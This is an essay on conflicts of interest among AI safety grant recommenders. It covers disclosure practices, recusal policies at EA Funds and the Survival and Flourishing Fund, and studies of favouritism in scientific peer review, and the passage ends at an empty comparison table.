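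Council rules barred reviewers from rating applicants they were tied to, so the bonus came from the other committee members. Wennerås and Wold concluded that these supposedly neutral reviewers were raising their scores for their colleagues' associates. If so, keeping the conflicted person out of the scoring doesn't remove the conflict.

Nepotism may not explain the whole bonus, though. Wennerås and Wold measured what applicants had already published but didn't follow their later work, so they couldn't run a test like Li's. An applicant trained in a committee member's lab might have had skills that a list of papers didn't show, and the rest of the committee might have known that the lab trained people well. Affiliated applicants did have better publication records on average. Wennerås and Wold considered whether these applicants belonged to a scientific elite, but objected that equally productive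 outsiders deserved the same reward.

Sandström and Hällsten (2008), in *Persistent nepotism in peer-review*, repeated the analysis with later applications for Swedish medical research grants, adjusting for differences between committees and between fields. Women now scored about 10% higher than comparable men, whereas in 1995 they had scored lower. Applicants with ties still received a bonus of about 15%. It is reassuring that this result held for new applicants and despite the change in how reviewers treated women, but hidden merit is as hard to distinguish from favouritism in this study as in the earlier one.

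Both Swedish studies relied on ties that committee members had reported and the council had recorded, as Sandstrom (2011) pointed out in a conference paper. Applicants whose friendships with members went unreported were counted as having no ties. If those friendships also helped applicants, the true bonus was larger than the measured one. Sandstrom added that few people study conflicts of interest in grant review because they can't get the data.

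The least favourable evidence comes from a draft paper on the National Natural Science Foundation of China. Huang (2022) found that researchers connected to a member of the review panel were more likely to win grants, and that closer connections helped more. The connected researchers also had weaker publications than the unconnected ones, and fewer as first author. If the panels had mainly been using inside knowledge to identify talent, the connected researchers should have had publication records at least as strong.

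These results may differ because the kind of tie matters. A reviewer who has read and cited someone's papers knows the work well and owes the person nothing, while a colleague or friend may know it even better but has stronger reasons to be kind. The findings fit this explanation, but none of the studies compared the two kinds of tie directly, and they also differ in country, period and method. Boudreau (2026) reviewed randomised experiments on peer review and noted that researchers have done little to establish cause and effect in this area.

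### What changes when the grantee works on AI safety

The ties in AI safety are mostly closer than the ones Li studied. An NIH committee would have barred our list's author from voting on a former employer if they had still worked together. In AI safety, recommenders sometimes rate friends, collaborators and even their own organisations. Li's finding is therefore reassuring about a recommender who has read and used a group's research, but it is much weaker evidence about one who shares an office with the group's staff.

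The number of reviewers also matters. On a committee of 30, the other members can dilute one reviewer's favouritism, but also that reviewer's knowledge. A blogger has no committee, so if they overrate a friend's group by 20%, the whole error reaches readers. Survival and Flourishing Fund panels are somewhere in between. They have several evaluators who can argue with each other, but fewer strangers among them than NIH panels have.

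Some differences between the fields suggest that inside knowledge could be more useful in AI safety than in medicine, at least for very young projects, though none of these studies measured that. NIH applicants had nearly finished much of the research they described, and a competent outsider could read it. A new AI safety group may have only two founders and a plan. A former colleague may know that one founder finishes projects and the other doesn't, which an outsider couldn't learn from the application.

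But knowing the people helps a recommender only if the recommender has learned from feedback which qualities lead to good results. Medical researchers get a lot of feedback. *Does peer review choose the best science?*, from Science in the Classroom, describes a study of 130,000 successful NIH applications. Recommenders in AI safety get very little feedback, and may come to mistake a friend's confident progress reports for it.

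The lack of outcome data also makes Li's test impossible to run. Separating c from d in the equation requires knowing how good the tied and untied grantees turned out to be. Without that information, no one can tell whether a recommender praises a friend's group because it is excellent or because it belongs to a friend.

### Can past grants settle it?

Someone could try the test on AI safety grants that are now several years old. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, checked the outcomes of grants from the Long-Term Future Fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Sempere searched online for each grantee and compared the results with what one might have hoped for at the start.

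| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

These results can't show whether ties helped or hurt. Sempere didn't sort the grants by whether a fund manager knew the grantee, and kept most of the individual assessments private to spare people from having their work judged publicly. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do better, which hints that a track record is informative but leaves open whether friendship is.

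Even with a full list of ties, 23 grants would be too few to tell whether grants to people the managers knew did better or worse than the others. If half had gone to people they knew, the success rates of the two halves would have to differ by about 40 percentage points to rule out chance with any confidence. Li needed tens of thousands of applications to detect effects of less than one percentage point.

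The outcomes are also harder to measure than citations. One of the clearest successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His average audience per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but Sempere couldn't tell whether the videos had served their purpose of producing researchers or donors.

A researcher studying this further could start with the Long-Term Future Fund's own explanations of its grants, such as *April 2019* (2019), which covers 21 grantees and $875,150. But these explanations include only the ties that a fund manager chose to mention, and they leave out rejected applicants. In a proper test, managers would record every tie to an applicant when they rate the application, even if they reject it, and someone without ties would judge the results years later.

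Finding that person isn't easy, as Sempere's own review shows. Sempere left out five further grants because of a perceived conflict of interest. They were worth $195,000, about a fifth of the money in the two rounds. Of the money in the grants Sempere did assess, 36% went to grants with very little public information. Sempere followed up on some of the grantees with little online and found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Someone closer to them would probably have known about it already.

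## What ties do recommenders tell their readers about?

Some recommenders describe each tie beside the group it concerns. Others give one general warning, disclose their ties only to colleagues, or don't publish their own names. Counting disclosed conflicts is therefore a poor way to compare recommenders, because someone who discloses every tie may look worse than someone who has more ties but lists none.

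### Ties described one by one

Mowshowitz's 2025 list of nonprofits has some of the most detailed disclosures in the field. Most of its 83 entries are for AI safety groups. The first two, Balsa Research and Mowshowitz's own blog, come under the heading "Organizations that Are Literally Me". Five more describe a role or financial relationship that a donor would want to know about.

| Entry | What Mowshowitz discloses | What else a donor might ask |
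|---|---|---|
| Balsa Research | Leads it; doesn't intend to take pay unless donations become substantially larger | How much larger? |
| Mowshowitz's blog | Would receive the money; anonymous donors already pay for full-time writing | Who are the donors? |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Sits on the board of its former umbrella organisation; has long relationships with everyone involved | Did Mowshowitz rate it in funding rounds? |
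| Good Ancestor Foundation | It helps handle the funding for Mowshowitz's work | How much money, and since when? |
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | Sits on the board; involved since before it existed | How long on the board? |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Recommender in three rounds | Which of the listed groups did Mowshowitz back there? |
| Manifund | Regrantor, and open to receiving more money to regrant | How large is the budget? |

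Mowshowitz also mentions smaller ties in passing, including that he has advised the AI Whistleblower Initiative and helped fund the Topos Institute, a mathematics group.

The Lightcone disclosure matters most, because Lightcone is Mowshowitz's top pick in any category. Mowshowitz urges readers to fund Lightcone in the introduction to that part of the list, before giving the disclaimer near the top of Lightcone's own entry. CFAR, which runs workshops on reasoning, used to be Lightcone's parent organization and still has some links to it. Mowshowitz adds that LessWrong carries the blog's posts and that Lighthaven has hosted several conferences Mowshowitz enjoyed, and concludes, "So I am conflicted here." The disclosure is enough to make a reader wary, but it leaves out what Mowshowitz did about the conflict.

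In 2025, Mowshowitz served on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Freedom Track panel, which recommended only $26,000 for Lightcone out of almost $14 million. The Main Track recommended $1,245,000. Mowshowitz may have abstained and the other two Freedom Track members may not have been keen on Lightcone, or the panel may have expected the Main Track to fund it. The disclaimer could have settled this by saying whether he abstained.

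In the Good Ancestor entry, Mowshowitz uses the tie as part of the argument for the foundation. The foundation prepares for disasters such as nuclear war and internet failures, and one of its projects is an emergency satellite system. Mowshowitz writes that one sign of its good decisions is that it keeps helping with the blog's funding and makes the process easy, then tells readers to take the conflict into account. This experience is evidence that the foundation is pleasant to deal with, but it has little bearing on whether the satellites are a good idea.

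Balsa, the blog, Lightcone, Good Ancestor and CFAR are all rated "high" confidence, as is a little under half of the whole list. Favouritism could explain this pattern, but so could the definition of the rating. "High" means that Mowshowitz has enough information to be confident that a group is at least a good pick, and people know more about groups they work with. A donor who reads the rating as a measure of quality will give those groups credit for being familiar to him.

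### What an itemised list can miss

Even a careful list leaves some ties out. Mowshowitz says the blog's anonymous donors share opinions when asked but never try to influence decisions. That is reassuring about deliberate pressure, but readers can't check whether any of those donors runs, funds or works for a group on the list.

Mowshowitz's entry for MIRI names Malo Bourgon as one of its leaders but doesn't mention that Bourgon and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, were recommenders in the same 2025 round as Mowshowitz. They sat on a different panel, and Mowshowitz's panel supplied nearly all of the recommendation for MIRI. Serving in the same round is a weak tie and the fund had already published the recommenders' names, so this is a small omission. Mentioning the tie would still have helped a donor who treats the fund's recommendation and Mowshowitz's list as two separate endorsements of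 MIRI.

The Bramble Center, a kind of spin-off from CFAR, has the same leader and is listed directly after it. Mowshowitz mentions knowing the people involved but doesn't repeat the conflict warning from the CFAR entry. Readers who jumped straight to the Bramble Center entry might not make the connection, though anyone reading from top to bottom would.

The undisclosed ties of unnamed sources are a bigger gap. Mowshowitz had too little time to investigate everyone and often relied on other people's opinions. AI Safety Cape Town made the list because someone whose opinion Mowshowitz values gave the plan and the people behind it a strong endorsement. A trusted source with experience in the UK government vouched for a British think tank, and fellow recommenders praised the leader of the ARM Fund. Readers can't tell whether these sources had no ties to the people they praised or were their old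 colleagues. Readers do learn about Mowshowitz's own ties, but much of the judgment in these entries came from other people. A recommender could ask each source about ties and publish the answers without naming anyone.

Readers also can't see the ties behind an omission. Mowshowitz left out a group if he thought it was a poor choice for extra money, or if he expected his full opinion to do it more harm than good. Groups could also ask to be left out, and several did. This spares people embarrassment, but a group could be missing because of a low opinion, a lack of time or its own request.

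### When the same author writes again

Recommenders don't always repeat their disclosures in later posts. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Mowshowitz urged wealthy donors to join Lightcone's new platform, calling it an urgently needed idea and a neutral place to coordinate. The post discloses that Mowshowitz would be an evaluator in the first round and, separately, that evaluators receive 2% of the money that goes through them, so readers can infer that Mowshowitz stood to receive that share. It doesn't mention the CFAR board seat or the long relationships with Lightcone's staff, both of which Mowshowitz had disclosed the year before. Readers also can't tell from the post whether the board seat had ended.

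The Giving Tuesday post of 1 December 2026 discloses its main tie. Mowshowitz and Balsa share the byline, and the opening lines call Jennifer Chen "my colleague" and the text that follows "our" fundraising letter. Mowshowitz then promises an update on "my other philanthropic efforts and top picks", with a focus on Lightcone Commons. An attentive reader can infer from the word "other" that Mowshowitz also takes part in Lightcone Commons.

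Chen's letter shows how much the appeal matters to Balsa. The group usually brings in about $100,000 a year and received $280,000 in 2025, so the $650,000 it wants is more than twice what it raised that year. Balsa also works on a different problem from most of Mowshowitz's picks. It wants to repeal the Jones Act, a century-old US law that restricts shipping between American ports. Mowshowitz acknowledges this, writing that AI has to be the central focus but other things matter too.

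The 2025 list names Mowshowitz as Balsa's leader, while Chen's letter mentions only help with advice and fundraising. Both descriptions may be fair, since the list warns that the "leader" it names is sometimes whoever handles the fundraising. But a leader has more at stake than an adviser, so readers would benefit from knowing how many hours a month Mowshowitz spends on Balsa.

### One warning for every group

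Larks, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, reviewed AI safety organisations every year for six years. The reviews compared each group's research output with its budget, as a financial analyst might assess a company. Larks's approach to disclosure in the last review, which covered the year to November 2021, was very different from Mowshowitz's.

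Larks had previously held strict standards on conflicts of interest and criticised other people for laxer ones, which was easier when Larks had few conflicts. By 2021 Larks had many, and could not disclose some of them individually because of another ethical obligation. Larks therefore asked readers to assume a possible conflict with every organisation in the review. Larks also advised against reading the whole document, but told everyone to read the section on conflicts.

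A commenter objected that if everything counts as a conflict, nothing does, and suggested sorting the groups into those with no conflict, a mild one, or a moderate to strong one. This would give readers something to act on while keeping the details private. Larks agreed that it would be much more useful and had written something similar in an earlier draft, but the obligation made it difficult to reveal even that a conflict with a particular group existed.

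The commenter was right that the warning does little to help someone choose between groups. A reader who lowers every estimate by 20% ends up with the same ranking. The warning is useful mainly for deciding how much to trust Larks compared with another reviewer.

Labelling only some of the conflicts could have been worse, though. Suppose a reviewer covers 20 groups, has ties to six and is free to disclose four. If the reviewer labels those four, readers will assume the other 16 are free of conflicts, and they will be wrong about two. A vague warning about all 20 avoids that false assurance. Larks could perhaps have given the number of conflicted groups without naming them, since readers would react differently to three conflicts than to 20. It is unclear whether the obligation allowed even that.

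In the same review, Larks complained that a lack of disclosure made it very difficult to investigate Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute properly. The university had temporarily banned the institute from fundraising, and Larks didn't know exactly why. Readers of the review had much the same difficulty assessing Larks, who also left information undisclosed.

In August 2022, Larks announced that there would be no review that year. The first reason listed was the time the reviews took, and the second was that Larks had a lot of conflicts of interest. Larks also doubted that the reviews still helped small donors. If a large funder such as Open Philanthropy already supported a big group, a small donation would mostly replace money the funder would have given anyway. If large funders had rejected a big group, a donor who disagreed with them was probably wrong. If large funders had never heard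 of a small group, Larks probably couldn't help either. Larks had also written the reviews partly to stay involved in the community and no longer needed them for that.

One person replied that Larks could hire a research assistant, because so few people investigate the whole field in depth. Another thought the reviews might be more valuable than ever, now that there was more activity to assess. An assistant would have saved Larks time, but would have solved the conflict problem only by making the judgments too. Larks didn't say how much the conflicts mattered to the decision to stop, so they may not be why the reviews ended, but they did make it harder for an experienced reviewer with high standards to continue.

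### Disclosures that only colleagues see

Open Philanthropy's public descriptions of grants used to disclose relationships between its staff and the grantees. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it generally ended this practice in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It left a few in place because people had already discussed them publicly or because they were important to the case for a grant.

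Open Philanthropy gave two reasons. Its view of what was important to share had changed, and some disclosures seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees unnecessarily. Grant investigators still had to disclose relevant relationships internally, and the people approving a grant considered those relationships before approving it. Open Philanthropy also kept the option of publishing a tie when that would help others learn from its work and give more effectively.

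The privacy argument has some force, especially for grantees. A researcher who applies for a grant hasn't agreed to let the funder publish a friendship or a former romance where future employers could find it. Vague wording often doesn't hide the person's identity. If a funder reports a "close personal relationship with a member of staff" at a three-person group, most people who know the staff will know who it is.

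But the argument is much weaker for ordinary professional ties. A past job is often already on someone's public profile, and a funder could disclose it while keeping friendships private. Removing old disclosures also removed a public record that could have helped researchers test whether grants to connected people turn out better.

How much disclosure Open Philanthropy owed its readers is debatable. A fund manager spends money from donors who read the fund's pages, whereas Open Philanthropy mostly advised very wealthy funders who could ask it questions directly. Small donors who copied its grants had given it nothing. But it knew that other people used its work, since it mentioned their giving as a reason to make exceptions.

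The current policy summary from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) doesn't commit it to disclosing individual ties to the public. Internally, each grant investigator must keep a list of relationships and financial interests and update it at least once a year. Staff must also report any gift worth more than $50 that they can't politely refuse. They aren't penalised for disclosing too much, but failing to disclose a potential conflict may count as a performance issue.

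Coefficient Giving tells outside readers in general terms that many of its team members work with, or are personally close to, organisations that benefit from its grants. This is much like Larks's warning, but Coefficient Giving also has colleagues and lawyers who see the details and can act on them. That makes its decisions more trustworthy if the internal process works, but it doesn't help a donor judge how much an old friendship contributed to a particular grant.

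GiveWell, a charity recommender, is more open about its ties. Its *Relationship Disclosures* names three current employees who used to work at IDinsight, a research organisation for which GiveWell has recommended several grants. It also covers board members. For one of them, it discloses a relationship with two people who help choose some of the directors of the AI company Anthropic, along with the member's recusal from board decisions about those two people and the organisations they lead.

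GiveWell's British arm also has rules about where to disclose relationships. On the arm's disclosure page, GiveWell (2022) promised to show highly important relationships in many places, including alongside its top charities. Less important ones appear only on that page. The page covers social, romantic, family and financial relationships. When the page was published, GiveWell hadn't judged any of them important enough to show more widely.

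GiveWell's practice suggests that Open Philanthropy could have kept publishing professional ties when it stopped publishing personal ones. It doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy was wrong about privacy, because jobs and board seats are less sensitive than friendships and may be easier to disclose in global health, where recommenders and grantees are less likely to share a social circle.

### Recommenders without names

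Three recommenders kept their names private in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Two were on the six-member Main Track panel and one was on the three-member Freedom Track panel. Those two panels recommended about $29 million of the round's $34.33 million. If the members of each panel had equal influence, the anonymous recommenders accounted for about $9.7 million. The real figure could be quite different, because Jaan Tallinn decides how much to defer to each person.

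The fund was more open in 2025 than the year before, when six of the twelve recommenders were anonymous. It hasn't published their reasons, but they may have wanted to mark down prominent groups without worrying about future jobs there, or to prevent applicants from lobbying them. According to Mowshowitz, Tallinn had a similar concern and created the fund largely to take donation decisions out of his own hands, so that people who talked to him would have less reason to ask for money.

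Mowshowitz's experience suggests that recommenders can be named publicly without facing unbearable pressure. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, written after four rounds with the fund, Mowshowitz worries that evaluating grants could make conversations with other people less honest, but reports that this hasn't happened so far. This is only one case, and an established writer with independent funding can withstand more pressure than a junior researcher whose next employer might be one of the applicants. If recommenders couldn't stay anonymous, some junior researchers would probably decline to serve.

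When a recommender is anonymous, readers can't look for conflicts of interest or check whether that person has given good advice before. They may also count the same person twice, once as an unnamed panel member and again as someone who publishes a list under their own name. Such double counting matters more when a donor relies heavily on agreement between recommenders.

Tallinn, the funder, has less need of public names because he can ask recommenders about their ties directly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could publish some of this information without identifying anyone, such as how many anonymous recommenders work for grantees and whether any of them rated their own organisation. If the answer were none, publishing it would have almost no effect on anyone's privacy, but if it were one, the fund would have to make sure that the details didn't identify the person.

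Funders can also be anonymous. The tentative funders for the first round of *Lightcone Commons* included two anonymous donors, who planned to give at least $5 million between them. Evaluators can also limit who sees their evaluations, and Habryka expected more of them to do so if the number of funders grew. An outside donor may therefore see that a group received a grant without knowing who paid for it or what the evaluators thought.

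### A disclosure that readers can use

The examples above suggest that a disclosure should include a date, which would show whether Mowshowitz still held his CFAR board seat in 2026; an amount, which would show how much the Good Ancestor tie matters; and an account of what the recommender did, which would explain the small Lightcone recommendation. The disclosure should appear beside the recommendation, because few readers will look for a separate page, and again whenever the recommender praises the same group.

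If someone published a list of ten groups and had once worked at the top pick, a 60-word disclosure might be enough.

> I worked at Fernhill Research from March 2022 to April 2024, earning about $90,000 a year. I have no financial interest in it now, but I have lunch with two of its staff most months. I ranked it first. Before publication, a reviewer with no ties to Fernhill scored all ten groups and put it third, but I kept my order.

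## When do recommenders step aside, and what does it cost?

The recommender who disclosed an old job at Fernhill still ranked it first. A recusal rule would have prevented that ranking. AI safety funders mostly agree that recommenders should stay out of decisions about their partners, close relatives and own organisations, but they disagree about friends and collaborators. In a small field, the person with the tie often understands the application best, so a good project can miss out on a grant when that person steps aside. Recusal does little harm if a colleague can judge the project just as well.

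### The Long-Term Future Fund's draft rules

In February 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund published a draft policy, *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*. Habryka (2020), in *Request for Feedback*, explained that the fund expected to make a significant share of its grants to people and groups its members already knew, so it would rarely require recusal and would publish ties to make up for that. The draft treated the main ties as follows.

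| Fund member's tie to the applicant | Recusal required? | Disclosure required if the member votes? |
|---|---|---|
| Current partner, or a partner until less than a year ago | Yes | Doesn't apply |
| Close family | Yes | Doesn't apply |
| Substantial romantic relationship that ended more than a year ago | No | Yes, publicly |
| Housemate | No | Yes, publicly |
| Applicant employs or funds the member's very close friend | No | Yes, publicly |
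| Close friend, seen for about four hours a month | No | Yes (audience not specified) |
| Collaborator on a project involving at least $10,000 or more than 50 hours' work | No | Yes (audience not specified) |
| Ordinary friend | No | No |

The fund planned to publish these ties only when it made a grant, and it generally kept recusals private. A member who didn't want an old relationship made public could therefore step aside without disclosing it publicly. Rejections would carry no conflict statement, which Habryka regretted because it left many decisions without accountability. The draft listed rivalry, past quarrels and large favours as reasons to consider disclosing a tie, but the fund would not publish a rivalry if the member helped reject the rival's application.

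A stricter rule applied to members' own organisations, under a general policy for all the funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism. That policy, also still a draft, counted a group as a member's own if the member worked or volunteered there, had worked there in the past 12 months, expected to work there, advised it much as a board member would, or had a substantial financial interest in it. It also counted a group that employed the member's partner or close relative. Members couldn't propose a grant to their own organisation, argue for one or vote on one. They could answer colleagues' questions neutrally and could argue against the grant.

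Under these rules, the person who wrote the Fernhill disclosure would have had to stay out of any decision about Fernhill until April 2025, a year after leaving, but could have voted from then on. Lunch with two of the staff most months probably wouldn't amount to four hours, but two years of working together would count as a past collaboration, which the person would still have had to disclose.

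### Would wider recusal lose the best grants?

In a comment, Will Bradshaw called the draft too lax and wanted recusal for close friends and active collaborators, and disclosure for ordinary friends. An anonymous commenter doubted that anyone could vote objectively on a housemate, a close friend or a partner's boss, especially if the applicant badly needed the money. Ben Pace thought disciplined people could, citing chief executives who decide sensibly when to move or fire colleagues they are close to. A company's results eventually show whether its chief executive was too kind to a friend, but an AI safety fund gets little feedback of that sort, so the comparison is weaker than it looks.

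Habryka objected to wider recusal mainly on practical grounds. The fund had a small, part-time team, and usually only one or two members knew enough about a project to assess it. Those members were also the most likely to have ties to it, so he expected that requiring recusal for friendship would very often leave only one person to vote. It would also put projects at a disadvantage for having worked with grantmakers, and give grantmakers a reason to keep their distance from the projects that excited them most.

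Habryka's example was CSET, a think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded. He believed that Open Philanthropy's staff had worked on the projects that grew into CSET, and that they knew more than anyone about the grants that followed. This was his impression, and he said he didn't know Open Philanthropy's internal rules. Even if he was right, recusal might not have prevented the grant, because Open Philanthropy had full-time staff and a colleague could have spent a week or two checking the case. The Long-Term Future Fund could rarely spare that much time.

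Some commenters worried more about disclosure than about recusal. One objected to publishing anything about past relationships, since applicants might stay away to protect their privacy. Another, HowieL, pointed out that a precise threshold for friendship would create awkwardness for members, because not disclosing a friend would signal that the friendship wasn't close. Others thought the frank wording about sex and drugs would put off conservative donors. Habryka defended the detail. He said that more than half of the clearest abuses of power he had seen arise from conflicts of interest stemmed from romantic relationships, and that the vaguer policies of the institutions involved had done almost nothing about them.

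### Can someone inform a decision without making it?

Several commenters proposed a compromise in which the conflicted member supplies information and the others decide. Ozzie Gooen compared it to hiring, where one person can recommend a candidate and others do the interviews. Jonas Vollmer saw almost no downside, because the fund would still hear what the conflicted member knew and the others would have to look at the application more carefully.

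Habryka thought this could go wrong in two ways. The other members might take their colleague's word, because the whole team could spend no more than about an hour on each grant. Their votes would then look like independent judgments but would mostly reflect how much they trusted the colleague. Or the colleague might stop arguing for the grant, and it would fail because nobody else understood it. Habryka said the second usually happened when someone stepped aside, and that he had never seen a group handle the problem well.

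Larks agreed that taking a colleague's word would defeat the purpose, but concluded that recusal should be stricter, as it is for a US Supreme Court judge, who takes no part in the debate or the vote after stepping aside. Larks suggested that the other managers research the application themselves, which would also reduce the fund's bias towards people in its own community.

Research on grant committees partly supports each of them. In Sweden, applicants tied to a committee member got higher scores even though that member didn't rate them, whereas Li's US data suggest that a committee judges worse without anyone who knows the work. The middle way should therefore work best when the conflicted member's knowledge is easy to check. A colleague who has never met the applicant can use "She finished her last two projects, and here are the reports," but "She's the most promising researcher I know"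 relies on the speaker's judgment, which the friendship gives the colleague reason to doubt.

Checking takes time, though perhaps less than Habryka feared. If a fund has ten conflicted applications in a round and a colleague needs four hours to look into each, the checks take 40 hours, or a week of full-time work. A fund with paid staff could manage that, but a few part-timers might not. The fund could save much of that time by counting the votes with and without the conflicted member. If a grant passes four to one and one of the four is the applicant's friend, it still passes three to one without the friend's vote, so nobody needs to look into that application.

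At the time, when the only strong supporters of a grant had a weak conflict, the fund's members looked for more references and other outside evidence, but usually still counted the conflicted votes. Habryka considered writing a rule to give those votes less weight, but thought it might be too detailed because the fund would have to rewrite it whenever its voting method changed.

Hamish Hobbs proposed a less burdensome safeguard, based on how the Australian Public Service handles conflicts. Each member would report any tie that a reasonable outsider might think had influenced a decision. One other person in the organisation would then choose between recusal, public disclosure, a second opinion and doing nothing, and would keep a private record. Hobbs thought a single email exchange would often be enough. Habryka had raised the idea of an outside board, but worried that extra boards spread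 responsibility until nobody really has any. Giving the job to one named person would avoid most of that problem.

### What EA Funds did next

The 2020 draft doesn't seem to have become final. EA Funds later told all its fund managers to follow a working version of an internal policy, which it intended to polish and publish when it had more staff. This version came much closer to what the critics had asked for. By default, managers stepped aside for close friends, close colleagues and housemates as well as for partners. They also gave up access to the document where their colleagues evaluated the application, so that those colleagues could write freely.

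The policy also adopted the middle way. A manager who had stepped aside could still read the version of the application that EA Funds normally sent to outside referees, and send comments to the colleague in charge. That colleague had to make sure the others gave the comments appropriate weight. Treating the manager as a referee is sensible, because people already know to read a reference from a friend with some caution.

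EA Funds also planned for cases in which only someone with a conflict could judge an application. It would first try to send the application to another good grantmaker. If that was difficult, it preferred an evaluation by someone with a conflict to no evaluation or a much worse one. In one example, an AI safety researcher shares a home with the only available expert on the topic. EA Funds would discuss the conflict carefully, perhaps involve its director or trustees, and might still make the grant.

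The later EA Funds policy dropped the 2020 draft's requirement that managers tell the public about conflicts and recusals. Donors would have seen many conflicted votes under the draft and could have discounted those grants accordingly. They could expect fewer conflicted votes under the later policy, but would have to trust EA Funds to follow its own rules. The later policy is probably better for someone who gives to the fund without reading about individual grants, and worse for someone who uses the grants list to decide where to donate directly.

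The working policy covered every EA fund, so the Transformative AI Fund may have inherited it when replacing the Long-Term Future Fund. Donors can ask whether the managers still step aside from decisions involving close friends, and whether they publish the ties of those who don't.

### How a recusal works in the S-process

The S-process has no majority vote. The Survival and Flourishing Fund explains that it tends to fund projects that at least one recommender is excited about, not projects that everyone likes. A group can therefore lose a lot of money when its most enthusiastic recommender has to step aside, whereas a committee that votes can lose one member without much effect on the outcome.

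When Mowshowitz first served as a recommender, in 2021, the process worked like this:

1. The recommenders looked through the list of applicants and declared any conflicts of interest.
2. At their first meeting they voted on each declared conflict. If a new one came up later, they voted again.
3. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the group but otherwise stayed out of the discussion, and couldn't give it money.
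4. For each remaining group, the recommenders estimated the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how quickly the value fell in between. They kept revising these figures as they talked.
5. The funders decided how much money each recommender would control.
6. The software went round the recommenders in turn. Each turn sent $1,000 to the group that the recommender then valued most, taking into account what it had already received.

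The second step is an advantage over rules that leave the decision to the person with the tie, though colleagues can vote only on the ties they hear about. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from evaluating two groups that year. He fully agreed with the recusal for the Median Foundation but wasn't sure it was necessary for Lightcone. He believed his recusal had cost Lightcone a decent amount of money he would otherwise have given it, but he accepted the rule because he couldn't think of a change that wouldn't make things worse.

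In this example, recommenders A and B each control $200,000, and A works for a group called P. The limits below are the most that each recommender thinks a group should receive in total from everyone.

| Recommender | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | P, up to $200,000 | Q, up to $200,000 | R, up to $200,000 |
| B | Q, up to $200,000 | P, up to $50,000 | R, up to $200,000 |

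If A can fund P, A spends everything on P and B spends everything on Q. If A has to step aside on P, both fund Q first, and $100,000 from each brings Q to its limit. A then gives the remaining $100,000 to R. B gives $50,000 to P, which brings P to B's limit, and the last $50,000 to R. The table shows these two results and two variations.

| What happens | P receives | Q receives | R receives |
|---|---|---|---|
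| A funds P freely | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| A steps aside on P | $50,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| A steps aside, but B raises P's limit to $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| A steps aside and puts R ahead of Q | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The recusal moves $150,000 from P to R. If A liked P mainly because of the salary, that is an improvement. If A liked P because A had seen how good its work was, the funders and P are both worse off. The rule applies the same way in both cases. P's loss also depends heavily on B. If B had never heard of P, P would have received nothing.

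In the third row, B is A's friend and raises P's limit as a favour, perhaps without realising it. P receives twice as much as it otherwise would, although A has followed the rule. B has a tie to A, but none to P that anyone would think to declare. To catch this, recommenders would have to declare their ties to each other as well as to applicants.

The last row shows that A can affect what P receives without rating P. When A puts Q first, A pays half the cost of B's favourite group and B has money left over for P, but if A puts R first, B has to pay for Q alone and has nothing left for P. If A knew B's rankings, A could therefore send $50,000 to P, A's own employer, by putting Q first. This was possible in principle in 2021, because the recommenders could see roughly where the money was heading before they made their final choices. Mowshowitz's impression was that his colleagues cooperated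 and didn't manipulate their rankings in this way. A rule against it would be almost impossible to enforce, because A may honestly prefer Q.

### Changes since 2021

Several changes to the process affect conflicts. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) reported in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that recommenders could now describe a group's value piece by piece instead of with a single curve, which makes it easier to set a firm limit, such as a high priority for the first $100,000 and nothing after that. In the example, B could hold P to $50,000 more reliably than a recommender could have in 2021.

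Mowshowitz also complained that, because of the division into tracks, the three members of the Freedom Track could compare notes only with each other. When one of them steps aside, only two people on the track can still discuss the group. The other tracks can evaluate the same applications, though, so a group may find support there, as MIRI did in 2025.

If the 2021 rule still applied in later rounds, some of the overlaps look less worrying. Balsa's $33,000 in 2024 must have come from the two Freedom Track members other than Mowshowitz, and the Main Track's $46,000 for MIRI in 2025 must have come from the four members who didn't lead MIRI. Recusal would also help explain why Mowshowitz's track recommended so little for Lightcone in both years, though a lack of enthusiasm would too.

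Since 2024 the software has also added an imaginary recommender whose preferences are the average of everyone else's. In 2025 it accounted for $3.58 million, about a tenth of the money the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended. The effect of a recusal on this average depends on how the software handles missing ratings. Suppose ten of the 12 recommenders value a group's next dollar at 6 points and the other two step aside. The average is 6 if the software leaves out the two missing ratings, but 5 if it counts them as zeros, which would put the group at a disadvantage because people with ties to it recused themselves.

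Conflicts can also arise before the recommenders start work. Applicants now need an early "speculation grant" from a separate group of people, who have their own budgets and can stay anonymous. In 2024 an applicant needed at least $10,000 of this money to be sure of consideration, and could keep all of it even if the recommenders later proposed less. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one university lab received $480,000 this way that year, while the recommenders supported only $32,000. Nothing suggests a conflict of interest in this case, but it shows how much money can go out before any recommender can step aside.

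The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published rules for its 2026 round cover who can apply and what recommenders must do, but they include no rule on conflicts of interest. The fund may have one elsewhere or apply one privately. The published rules also let recommenders invite groups to apply and add applications that didn't receive a speculation grant. A good conflict rule would cover those powers too, since a recommender barred from funding a friend's group could still get it into the round.

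Recommenders and funders may also talk freely outside the process, and funders can make grants that the process didn't recommend. A recommender who has stepped aside could therefore still praise the group to Jaan Tallinn in private. Tallinn would presumably know about the tie, so this is less of a problem for him than for donors who later see only the grant.

### Rules at other funders

The table compares these practices with those of three other funders in the field and with the US National Institutes of Health, which gives out far more money and has far more reviewers to choose from.

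| Funder | What happens when a recommender has a tie | Who can stop the grant |
|---|---|---|
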